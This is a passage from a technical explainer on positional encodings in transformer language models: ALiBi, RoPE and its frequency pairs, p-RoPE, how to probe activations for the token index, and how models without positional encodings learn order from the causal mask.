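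ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") removes the learning as well. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty proportional to distance:

logit(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − s(i − j),  for j ≤ i

Each head has its own fixed slope s. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. In the head with the steepest slope, the weight of a token ten places back is multiplied by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. In the head with the shallowest slope, the factor is 0.96 at ten places and 0.02 at a thousand. Press and colleagues chose these slopes after trying about ten sets by hand. They also tried learned slopes, but the resulting models did not perform well on long inputs.

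ALiBi was designed to handle long inputs. Press and colleagues trained 16-layer models on Wikipedia text in windows of 512 tokens, then tested them on longer windows. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better). With sinusoids, perplexity stopped improving after about 20 extra tokens and began to worsen after 50. It was still improving at 200 extra tokens with RoPE and at 600 with the T5 biases. ALiBi models performed best at about twice the training length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. The T5 biases at least halved training speed in this implementation, although another group using different hardware and software had measured a slowdown of only 8.7%.

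An ALiBi model may get good perplexity on a long input without using all of it. Of the eight heads, even the one with the shallowest slope reduces the weight on a token a thousand places back by 98%, unless the token's content score is high enough to offset the penalty. Because the penalty is smallest for the current token and grows steadily with distance, position alone can never make a head attend more to the previous token than to the current one, whereas a learned T5 bias can.

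### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE, from *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), applies the circular motion of the sinusoidal formula directly to the queries and keys instead of adding a term.

Take one attention head whose queries and keys have d entries. Split each vector into d/2 pairs, numbered m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give pair m the frequency ωₘ = 1/10000^(2m/d). This is the sinusoidal formula again, with the size of the head in place of the width of the model. For a token at index i, turn pair m of its query through the angle ωₘi:

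(x, y) → (x cos ωₘi − y sin ωₘi,  x sin ωₘi + y cos ωₘi)

The rotary scheme rotates each pair of coordinates in the key at index j by the angle ωₘj in the same way. The model then takes the dot product, divides it by √d and applies softmax as usual.

The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that, before any rotation, pair m of the query points in direction α and pair m of the key in direction β. After rotation the directions are α + ωₘi and β + ωₘj. The angle between them is

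(α + ωₘi) − (β + ωₘj) = (α − β) + ωₘ(i − j)

Rotation leaves the lengths alone, so the two indices enter only through their difference. Writing φₘ for α − β in pair m, and adding up the pairs, gives

qᵢ · kⱼ after rotation = Σ |qₘ| |kₘ| cos(ωₘ(i − j) + φₘ)

The content of the two tokens sets the lengths and the starting angles φₘ, and the offset sets how far each angle rotates. The effect of distance therefore depends on the content of both tokens, unlike in T5 and ALiBi, where it is independent of content.

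A head with d = 4 has two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 0.01. Let the query be (1, 0, 1, 0) and the key (0, 1, 1, 0). The first pairs are at right angles and the second pairs are aligned, so without rotation the dot product is 1. The table shows the calculation for a query at index 5 and a key at index 3, then repeats it with both tokens 100 places later.

| | Query at 5, key at 3 | Query at 105, key at 103 |
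|---|---|---|
| Rotated query | (0.284, −0.959, 0.999, 0.050) | (−0.241, −0.971, 0.498, 0.867) |
| Rotated key | (−0.141, −0.990, 1.000, 0.030) | (−0.623, −0.782, 0.515, 0.857) |
| Product of the fast pairs | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Product of the slow pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dot product | 1.909 | 1.909 |
| Logit (divided by √4) | 0.955 | 0.955 |

All four rotated vectors are different, but the two scores are equal. For this query and key, the general formula reduces to sin(i − j) + cos(0.01(i − j)), which depends on the direction of the offset as well as its size. If the key is two places after the query instead of two places before it, the dot product falls to 0.091.

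### Why rotation?

Su and colleagues instead started from the requirement that the dot product of a query and a key depend on their positions only through the offset between them. They then looked for functions of a two-dimensional vector and its position that meet this requirement. Setting the two positions equal shows that the vectors' lengths can stay fixed. Moving one token by one place shows that the angle must then grow by a constant amount per token, so the vector rotates at a steady rate.

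This derivation produces one solution without showing how many others exist. In a blog post for the trading firm Jane Street, a machine-learning researcher set out to list them all. The post assumes that a scheme transforms queries and keys linearly, that only the difference between positions matters, and that the transformation varies continuously with that difference. If A(t) is the matrix for a shift of t, then shifting by s and afterwards by t must equal shifting by s + t:

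A(s + t) = A(s) A(t)

The only continuous solutions are matrix exponentials, A(t) = e^(tB) for some fixed matrix B. When B can be diagonalised, a change of basis splits every solution into single entries that grow or shrink exponentially and pairs that rotate while they grow or shrink. Growth would make attention scores increase without limit as the distance between tokens increases, so the usable options are no change, decay, rotation, and rotation with decay. RoPE uses pure rotation, while RetNet and Mamba-3, two alternatives to the standard transformer, use rotation with decay.

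Matrices that can't be diagonalised add terms that are polynomials in t. The simplest such matrix gives ALiBi's linear penalty if the query and key each get two extra entries. So, at least among schemes that transform queries and keys linearly, the choice is much narrower than the number of proposals suggests. T5's learned biases fall outside the classification because they can follow any function of the offset.

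### Speed, pairing and early results

In practice, programs don't build the full rotation matrix, because it is almost entirely zeros. They multiply the vector by a list of cosines. Then they take a copy of the original vector, swap the two entries of each pair, flip the sign of one, and multiply by a list of sines. Adding the two results gives the rotated vector. EleutherAI, a research collective that helped to spread the method, measured an overhead of 1–3% across a range of model sizes in 2021, after optimising the code. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) replaces the splitting and merging of vectors with matrix operations that give the same result and run faster on AI chips.

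Anyone reading queries or keys out of a model needs to know which entries form a pair. Su and colleagues pair neighbours, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Many programs pair each entry in the first half of the vector with the corresponding entry in the second half, the layout that *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. EleutherAI's two code libraries used different layouts. The choice doesn't affect what a model can learn, because training can put any feature in any entry, but weights trained with one layout give wrong results under the other.

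EleutherAI also compared RoPE with two older schemes in otherwise identical models. It ran the comparison at about 125 million and about 1.4 billion parameters, with a different training dataset for each size. The figures are perplexities on held-out text.

| Scheme | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | 16.59 | 9.393 |
| T5 biases | 16.46 | 9.234 |
| RoPE | 15.78 | 8.784 |

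The larger RoPE model also learned about 30% faster than the one with absolute embeddings. At both sizes, the improvement from T5 biases to RoPE was several times larger than the improvement from absolute embeddings to T5 biases, so being a relative scheme doesn't fully explain RoPE's advantage. Unlike T5 biases, RoPE lets the effect of distance depend on content, which might matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate this difference.

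### What reaches the residual stream

The schemes also differ in where they store position, which affects where to look for it in a model's activations. An absolute embedding enters the residual stream once, before the first layer, and remains part of each token's vector unless a later layer overwrites it. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. Each layer computes new queries and keys from the stream, rotates them, uses them to find the attention weights, and discards the rotated queries.

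| Scheme | Where position enters | What sets the effect of distance | Explicit position in the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embedding | input, once | learned query and key matrices | yes, through the input |
| Shaw and colleagues | keys and values, every layer | offset and query | yes |
| T5 biases | logits, every layer | offset alone | no |
| ALiBi | logits, every layer | offset alone | no |
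| RoPE | queries and keys, every layer | offset, query and key | no |

RoPE does not rotate the values. Press and colleagues pointed out that a layer's output is a weighted sum of values, so if the values carry no explicit position, neither does the output. ALiBi also keeps position out of the values, which they suspected helps models with long inputs.

In a RoPE model, the word "the" enters the first layer as the same vector at index 3 and at index 103, so a probe on that vector can't recover the index. RoPE then rotates each key through angles proportional to its absolute index. If the unrotated keys were the same for every token, a probe could recover the index from the rotated keys. The attention score doesn't reveal the absolute index, because the query is rotated by the same rule and its dot product with the key depends on position only through the offset between them.

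Because the cancellation is exact, numbering the tokens from 100 instead of 0 leaves the attention logits in every layer, and therefore the model's output, unchanged apart from rounding. The activations of RoPE models can still contain information about absolute position, but it has to come from something other than the rotations, such as the causal mask.

### Fast pairs and slow pairs in Gemma 7B

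Within one head, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Gemma 7B, a Google model with publicly available weights, uses these different frequencies. Its heads have 256 entries and therefore 128 pairs.

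They measured the length of each pair. A cosine never exceeds 1, so pair m can't contribute more than |qₘ||kₘ| to the dot product, and a pair with a short query or key contributes little. They averaged these lengths over ten quotations from Shakespeare and all 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, the slowest pairs were much longer on average than the others. The fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the rotation causes it.

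Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. In head 5, every token attends to itself, which puts all the large weights on the diagonal of the attention matrix. In head 8, every token attends to the one before it. Neither head's attention pattern depends noticeably on what the tokens are.

The rotation formula shows how to build such heads. If every token has the same query and the same key, and both point in the same direction, all the starting angles φₘ are zero and every cosine is at its maximum when i = j, which produces the diagonal head. Rotating every key forward by one token's worth produces a previous-token head, because the key at index i − 1 then lines up with the query at index i and no other key does. Making the vectors longer widens the gaps between logits, so the weight on the chosen token can be made arbitrarily close to 1 for inputs up to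 any fixed length. Barbero and colleagues proved this and found that Gemma's heads closely resemble the construction. They also proved that a single head in a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) cannot form either pattern.

Fast pairs do this job best because they separate neighbours. One token away from the peak, a pair with frequency 1 loses 46% of its maximum score, since cos 1 = 0.54, while a pair with frequency 0.01 loses only 0.005%. A single fast pair isn't enough, because its score also comes close to the maximum at other distances. The pair with frequency 1 does this every 44 tokens, after almost exactly seven turns. Combining several pairs with different frequencies rules out these false matches.

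The purpose of the diagonal heads is unclear. A token that attends only to itself receives information it already has in the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a flaw of training.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, extended the finding to other offsets and models. They found heads in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B that concentrate on a fixed offset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the offsets included 0, 1 and 2 and some above 500. The pattern persisted on randomly generated prompts, so it doesn't depend on meaningful text. Before rotation, the queries in such a head nearly all point in one direction, and so do the keys, as in the construction above. The logit is then a fixed sum of cosines in i − j, and the head attends to the offsets where the cosines reinforce one another. High and medium frequencies produced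 the peaks, while low ones contributed little.

The slowest pair turns by about 0.1 radian over 1,000 tokens, and cos 0.1 is 0.995, so a query and key that match in that pair get almost the same score from it whether they are one token or a thousand tokens apart. A head can therefore use slow pairs to detect a kind of content wherever it occurs nearby, and Barbero and colleagues think Gemma does this.

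One head they describe combines both uses. In this head, a token attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, so in "I'm" the "m" attends to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token at the start of the input. Fast pairs are active in this head, as the previous-token rule requires, and so is a narrow band of slow pairs that seems to direct attention to the BOS token.

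The evidence for this account is stronger for the fast pairs than for the slow pairs. A proof shows that the fast-pair mechanism works, the weights of a real model match it, and a second group found supporting results in three models. The evidence for the slow pairs is mainly a few examples and the distribution of lengths, which gives only an upper limit on each pair's influence. Barbero and colleagues found a similar concentration in the slow pairs of Llama 3.1 8B, and acknowledge that the middle frequencies could also play some part.

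### RoPE need not favour nearby tokens

Su and colleagues argued for RoPE partly on the grounds that the dot product shrinks as tokens move apart, which suits language because distant words usually have less to do with each other. Many later papers repeated the claim. However, the original proof shows only that an upper bound on the dot product's size tends to fall with distance. The dot product itself doesn't have to fall, and the bound also depends on the content of the query and key.

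The claim holds in one special case, when the query and key are perfectly aligned in every pair before rotation. All the cosines then start at 1, and rotation can only lower them. If every entry of the query and key is 1, the dot product is the same sum of cosines as for two sinusoidal position vectors (apart from a factor of 2), and it falls with distance in the same uneven way. Demonstrations of decay commonly use such vectors.

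When a query and key start out misaligned, rotation can bring them closer together. In the four-dimensional example above, the dot product rises from 1 at offset 0 to 1.909 at two places back and 1.986 at eight places back. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the score largest at exactly that distance. They also proved that if the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

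Queries and keys in trained models are neither perfectly aligned nor random, but the heads that Cheng and colleagues found at offsets above 500 show that decay isn't inevitable in practice. The ICLR blog post *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* describes decay breaking down once the input exceeds the training length. Its experiments point to a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys as a possible cause. This is plausible from the formula, because an obtuse starting angle has a negative cosine, which rotation can raise. Unlike RoPE, ALiBi applies a penalty that grows with distance regardless of content.

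### When slow pairs turn too far

Slow pairs can match content reliably only while they have barely turned. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the slowest pair turns by 0.8 radian over 8,000 tokens, and a perfect match in that pair then adds about 30% less to the score. After about 31,400 tokens the pair has made half a turn, and a perfect match lowers the score by as much as it first raised it. Over 128,000 tokens, the context length of Llama 3.1, the pair turns by 12.8 radians, or 2.04 full turns.

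Barbero and colleagues proved a general version of this for a head with a single frequency. However slow the rotation, a long enough input contains offsets at which the head fails to pick out its target. They believe this is why Llama 3's developers raised the base of the frequency formula from 10,000 to 500,000. With the larger base, the slowest pair turns by only about a quarter of a radian over 128,000 tokens. If RoPE doesn't generally cause attention to decay, the usual earlier explanation, that a larger base slows the decay, is hard to defend. Other methods, such as YaRN, rescale the frequencies of an already trained model.

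A more direct remedy is to stop rotating the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary RoPE, and p = 0 gives NoPE. They trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma from scratch on 8,000-token inputs from the Wiki and FlanV2 datasets and compared the perplexities.

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
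| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Fastest quarter rotated (p = 0.25) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest three quarters rotated (p = 0.75) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Slowest three quarters rotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated gave the best result on both datasets, but it improved on ordinary RoPE by only about 0.5% on Wiki and 0.01% on FlanV2. Differences that small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. On Wiki, even leaving the fastest quarter unrotated gave a slightly better result than ordinary RoPE. It is safer to conclude that a model loses nothing at this length when its slowest pairs carry no positional information.

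The difference from NoPE is much larger. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs closed 83% of the gap between NoPE and RoPE on Wiki and 66% on FlanV2, so most of RoPE's benefit in these models comes from those pairs. In theory, leaving some pairs unrotated should help more on inputs far longer than 8,000 tokens, but Barbero and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test this.

### Current practice

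RoPE has displaced the other schemes in most large language models. GPT-3 used learned absolute embeddings in 2020. GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, helped to popularise RoPE, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families later adopted it. In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues called it the default in many language models, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a core component of transformers for language, images and three-dimensional data. For an image, a model can use some of the pairs for a patch's row and the rest for its column, so that attention depends on both the row and column offsets between patches.

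Cheng and colleagues cite technical reports from 2024 and 2025, which establish that RoPE was the standard choice in open-weight models of those years. The reports are weaker evidence about individual models released in 2026. The name "RoPE" also doesn't fully specify a model's scheme, because models that use it can differ in the base of their frequencies and in the share of dimension pairs they rotate.

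## Training a probe to read the token index

GPT-2's weights include a table of position vectors that can be read directly, but the table doesn't show how much positional information remains after several layers. A RoPE model has no such table. In both cases, researchers measure the positional information in a model's activations by training a probe to predict the token index from them. The index is decodable if the probe beats a baseline that has no access to the activations.

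### The procedure

Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream after each layer and train a separate probe for each one. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) probed 24-layer models this way in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. It is also useful to probe the embedding output, before any attention. In a RoPE model that vector depends only on the token, so a probe that succeeds there has only learned which words tend to occur where. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes for remaining output length, includes this check and numbers the embedding output as layer 0, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, use 0 for the output of the first layer.

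Every text should be long enough to include all the indices under study, so that each index occurs equally often. Hu and colleagues recorded every 16th token from index 128 to 8,191 in 64 training sequences, which gives 504 examples per sequence and about 32,000 in all. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) used 500 documents of up to 512 tokens, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and averaged the results of five runs.

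No document should appear in both the training and test splits. Attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each token's vector, so tokens 400, 401 and 402 of one article may have similar activations. If 400 and 402 are in the training split and 401 is in the test split, a probe can predict 401's index from features specific to that article.

The entries of an activation vector can differ greatly in scale, so the next step is to standardise them by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both should come from the training split alone, as in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), because using all the data would leak information about the test split.

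The probe can be a regression, which outputs one number, or a classifier, which outputs a score for every possible index. Either can be linear or have a hidden layer.

| Work | Type of probe | Form |
|---|---|---|
| *P-Transformer* (2022) | classification | linear |
| Haviv and colleagues | classification over 1,024 indices | two-layer |
| Lequeu and colleagues | regression | linear |
| Hu and colleagues | regression | two-layer, 64 hidden units |

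The choice between linear regression and a linear classifier affects which arrangements of position the probe can detect. Suppose the activations move once around a circle as the index runs from start to end. The index doesn't rise steadily along any straight direction, so the best linear regression explains only 61% of the variance in the index. A linear classifier can still identify every index, because each point on the circle has a larger dot product with itself than with any other point.

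A classifier needs examples of every index, and its training treats indices 500 and 501 as unrelated categories. Haviv and colleagues trained each probe for 10,000 steps on batches of 64,000 tokens, or 640 million tokens. A classifier also can't output an index it has no category for, so regression is the natural choice for inputs longer than those in the probe's training data.

The last step is to compute the mean absolute error (MAE) for each layer, which is the average distance, in tokens, between the predicted and true index on the test texts. Haviv and colleagues used this measure even though their probe was a classifier. Accuracy would count predictions of 501 and 3 for token 500 as equally wrong.

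### What an error of 50 tokens means

A probe's MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the error from always guessing the same index. If N indices are equally likely, the best constant guess is the middle one. Distances from the middle are spread evenly between 0 and N/2, so the average error is N/4. This baseline is 256 tokens for 1,024 positions and 2,016 tokens for the 8,064 indices from 128 to 8,191, the figure Hu and colleagues use.

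Guessing a random index each time is a weaker baseline. Its average error is about N/3, so comparing a probe with it makes the probe look better than it is. If the texts differ in length, low indices are more common than high ones. The best constant guess is then the median index in the training data, and its error can be well below a quarter of the longest text's length.

The probe removes a fraction of the baseline error equal to 1 − (probe MAE / baseline MAE). The table shows this fraction for a probe MAE of 50.

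| Indices | MAE of the constant guess | Error removed by a probe with an MAE of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 25 | none (the probe is twice as bad) |
| 0 to 511 | 128 | 61% |
| 0 to 1,023 | 256 | 80% |
| 128 to 8,191 | 2,016 | 98% |

Hu and colleagues average this proportion over all layers and call it decodability. For a model with T5 biases, decodability was 36.7%, so the probes were still off by about 1,280 tokens on average. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same formula for other quantities, but divides by the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

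An MAE of 50 on 1,024 positions is enough to tell the beginning of an input from the middle. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between tokens, the probe will correctly order two tokens 100 places apart about 87% of the time, but two adjacent tokens barely more than half the time. The same MAE could also come from a probe that is exactly right for 90% of tokens and wrong by 500 for the rest, so it helps to plot the errors as well as average them.

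Lequeu and colleagues report R², the share of the variance in the index that the probe explains. It was 0.82 in the fifth of six layers of their encoder with learned absolute embeddings. With 512 positions, this corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 63 tokens, or an MAE of about 50 if the errors are normally distributed. An R² of 0.82 and a 61% reduction in MAE can therefore describe the same probe, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

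### Controls and what they rule out

A flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this by comparing part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever it occurred. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising words. The gap between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks is called selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the way to check a probe.

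| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

For the token index, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels within each text and retrain the probe. The retrained probe should do no better than the constant guess on new texts. If it does better, some documents are probably in both the training and test splits. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between texts, which works because the labels in its tasks differ from text to text. Token indices are 0, 1, 2 and so on in every text, so swapping them would change nothing.

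The control needs repeating at every layer because a probe can memorise labels more easily from some layers than from others. In ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) plots the error for real and shuffled labels side by side at each layer.

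Testing the probe on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the result comes from the architecture. If the probe does as well on the copy, there is no reason to credit training with the positional information. This control matters because Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) decoded position from an untrained causal model with no positional encoding in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*.

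**Random tokens.** Content can reveal position too, since articles often open with a definition and sentences end with a full stop. Lequeu and colleagues built an encoder that stores position and content in separate parts of each vector, then probed both parts for how far through its sentence a token was. R² reached 0.76 for the content part but never exceeded 0.06 for the position part. A researcher probing an ordinary model could easily mistake such knowledge about sentences for a positional code.

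Feeding the model tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary removes these clues, because a token's identity is then unrelated to its index. But random tokens are nothing like the training data, and the model may process them differently. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) instead uses lists of 20 statements about which object is in which box, with the objects in a new random order each time. The sentences stay readable, but the object in a statement gives no clue to the statement's place in the list. Running a probe on both natural and random text also shows how much of its success on natural text could depend on content.

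**Linear and nonlinear probes.** *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a failed linear probe as weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, position might affect only the length of the activation vectors, while their directions are random and average to zero. Any linear function of the activations then has the same average at every index, so a linear regression learns nothing about position. A two-layer probe can still estimate the length and compute the index from it.

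Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason to distrust a large two-layer probe, but a weaker one for position than for parts of speech. A word's identity largely predicts its part of speech, whereas most words can occur at almost any index. The probe also receives only one token's vector at a time, so it can't count the preceding tokens. If a small two-layer probe succeeds on new texts where a linear one fails, the model most likely stores position nonlinearly.

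An average error over the whole input can hide large differences between early and late positions. In a model without positional encoding, Haviv and colleagues found that predictions of position were accurate near the start and became less precise later on. Each range of positions should be compared with its own baseline, because a probe that has learned nothing and always guesses the middle will look most accurate there. With 1,024 positions, its average error is 448 tokens in the first eighth of the input and 64 in the fourth.

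### Averaging instead of training

Averaging activations can also extract positional information, without training a probe. Taking the mean at one index, such as index 7, over many different texts largely cancels what is particular to each text and leaves what the activations at that index have in common.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turned this idea into a decomposition. Let h(c, t) be the activation vector at index t of text c in some layer, with all texts the same length. Then

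h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and indices. The positional mean vector pos(t) is the average over texts at index t, minus μ. The context vector ctx(c) is the average over all indices of text c, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is what is left after subtracting the other three terms, and it includes the effect of the particular word at that index.

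The table works through an example with two texts, three indices and a single number in place of each vector.

| | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Mean | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Text B | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5 | |
| pos | −2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | | |

The global mean μ is 5. For text A at index 2, the decomposition is 5 = 5 + 2.5 − 2 − 0.5, where the final −0.5 is the remainder. The positional terms always sum to zero across indices, because subtracting μ removes what all indices share.

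This averaging gives one vector per index, much like GPT-2's position table, but it can be done for any layer of any model. Researchers can plot these vectors, look for a helix, or remove them from the activations. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies the same kind of averaging to queries, keys and values as well as to layer outputs.

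On natural text, pos(t) also includes any content that tends to occur at a given index, such as the opening words of articles. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoided this by running each model on 32 sequences, each with a BOS token followed by 127 uniformly random tokens. The models were from the Pythia family, which uses RoPE. Wang averaged the residual stream at the input to the middle layer over the 32 sequences at each index, then subtracted the mean over all indices. This gave 128 positional vectors per model, and the same method worked for models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

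The method takes little compute, but averaging over 32 independent sequences reduces random variation only by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, so traces of individual tokens remain in each vector. Index 0 always holds the BOS token, so its average combines the effect of being first with the effect of being BOS. Some models also have an activation vector with an unusually large norm at index 0, which could dominate a principal component analysis of all 128 vectors. Repeating the analysis without index 0 would show whether the main directions reflect order among the other tokens.

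Averages also miss any positional information that doesn't shift the mean, such as a signal carried only by the length of the activation vectors. Activations can therefore encode position even when their mean is the same at every position.

### Decodable does not mean used

A low probe error shows that the activations contain the index in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. The model uses the index only if later layers respond to the directions that carry it, and a probe doesn't test whether they do. For instance, when Wang deleted the two main directions of GPT-2 Large's position table from the residual stream, the model lost only 2% of its ability to copy repeated text, although other directions may still have carried position.

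A model can also use position without storing a token index that a probe can read accurately. In Lequeu and colleagues' RoPE encoder, R² for the token index never rose above 0.32, while the encoder with absolute embeddings reached 0.99 in its early layers. Yet the two had the same average score on the GLUE language-understanding tasks (0.79), and the RoPE encoder scored higher at finding answers in a passage (0.86 against 0.82). The RoPE encoder can still take word order into account through the relative offsets between tokens.

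## What the causal mask reveals when no encoding is given

The proof that self-attention ignores order fails under a causal mask, so a decoder with no positional encoding (NoPE) could learn about order from the mask alone. How much it can learn depends first on its depth.

### Why one layer is not enough

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains the role of depth with two sequences, (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the tokens attend to these sets:

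| Attending token | Context in (a, b, c) | Context in (b, a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| First | {a} | {b} |
| Second | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| Third | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |

The third token is c in both sequences, so it has the same query, and it attends to the same keys and values. Its attention output is a weighted average of those values, which doesn't depend on their order. A one-layer model therefore predicts the same next token after both sequences.

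Tsai and colleagues had already shown that masked attention isn't permutation-equivariant. Irie points out that this alone doesn't make positional encodings unnecessary. A one-layer decoder without them isn't permutation-equivariant either, since reordering a sequence changes the context of its first token, but the decoder's prediction after the last token still doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones.

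In the second layer, c attends to the outputs of the first layer, which differ between the two sequences. The vector at the first position contains only a in one sequence and only b in the other. To illustrate with the numbers from the earlier three-word example, let a, b and c be dog = (1, 0), bites = (0, 1) and man = (1, 1), with identity matrices for all the weights and no residual connection or feed-forward network.

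| Output | dog, bites, man | bites, dog, man |
|---|---|---|
| dog, layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0.670, 0.330) |
| bites, layer 1 | (0.330, 0.670) | (0, 1) |
| man, layer 1 | (0.752, 0.752) | (0.752, 0.752) |
| man, layer 2 | (0.699, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.699) |

After one layer, "man" has the same vector in both sequences. After two layers, its vector leans towards whichever word came first.

The causal mask produces the bias toward early tokens without any special weights. Suppose every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of the first three. In the second layer, it averages the mixtures at the first three positions, where the first token's shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first token's share of the result is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611.

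| Layers of even attention | Share of first token | Share of second token | Share of third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are stacked, even when attention is uneven, as long as the weight matrices stay within certain bounds. Their model omits residual connections, which keep each token's own vector in the sum, so the share need not approach 1 in a real transformer.

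### Language models trained without encodings

Researchers found that decoders can work without positional encodings well before anyone published an explanation. In *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019) trained word-level language models for speech recognition on text from books, with and without sinusoidal encodings. The models without them had lower test perplexity at all three depths tested.

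| Layers | With sinusoids | No encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 24 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| 42 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The inputs were single sentences averaging about 20 words, so this was an easy test of whether a model can track position. The advantage also shrank as the models got deeper. Irie later wrote that the result had not become widely known and that many recent papers credited it to the wrong source.

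Haviv and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 with larger models and longer inputs. They trained a 247-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) in windows of 512 tokens, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text, in windows of 1,024 tokens. The table gives perplexities on held-out text.

| Encoding | WikiText-103 | The Pile |
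|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned absolute embeddings | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoids | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

The perplexity gap of 0.05 between no encoding and a learned table is only 0.4%. Haviv and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on WikiText-103 in which changing the random seed alone shifted perplexity by up to 0.9. Still, the model without an encoding was slightly worse than the one with a learned table at all four model sizes and all four input lengths they tried on the Pile. Its perplexity was higher than ALiBi's by 0.33 at 256 tokens and by 0.81 at 2,048. In Barbero and colleagues' later comparison at 2 billion parameters, the model without an encoding (NoPE) had about 9% higher perplexity on Wiki than the one with RoPE. These results support the claim that a learned table adds little to what a decoder can get from the mask and a good relative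 scheme adds more, which is narrower than the claim that decoders don't need positional encodings.

Haviv and colleagues also trained encoders to fill in masked words in 128-token inputs. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned positional embeddings and 147.18 with no positional encoding. An encoder with neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask can't tell one masked word from another. The contrast with the decoders is strong evidence that they get positional information from the causal mask.

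### What the probes found

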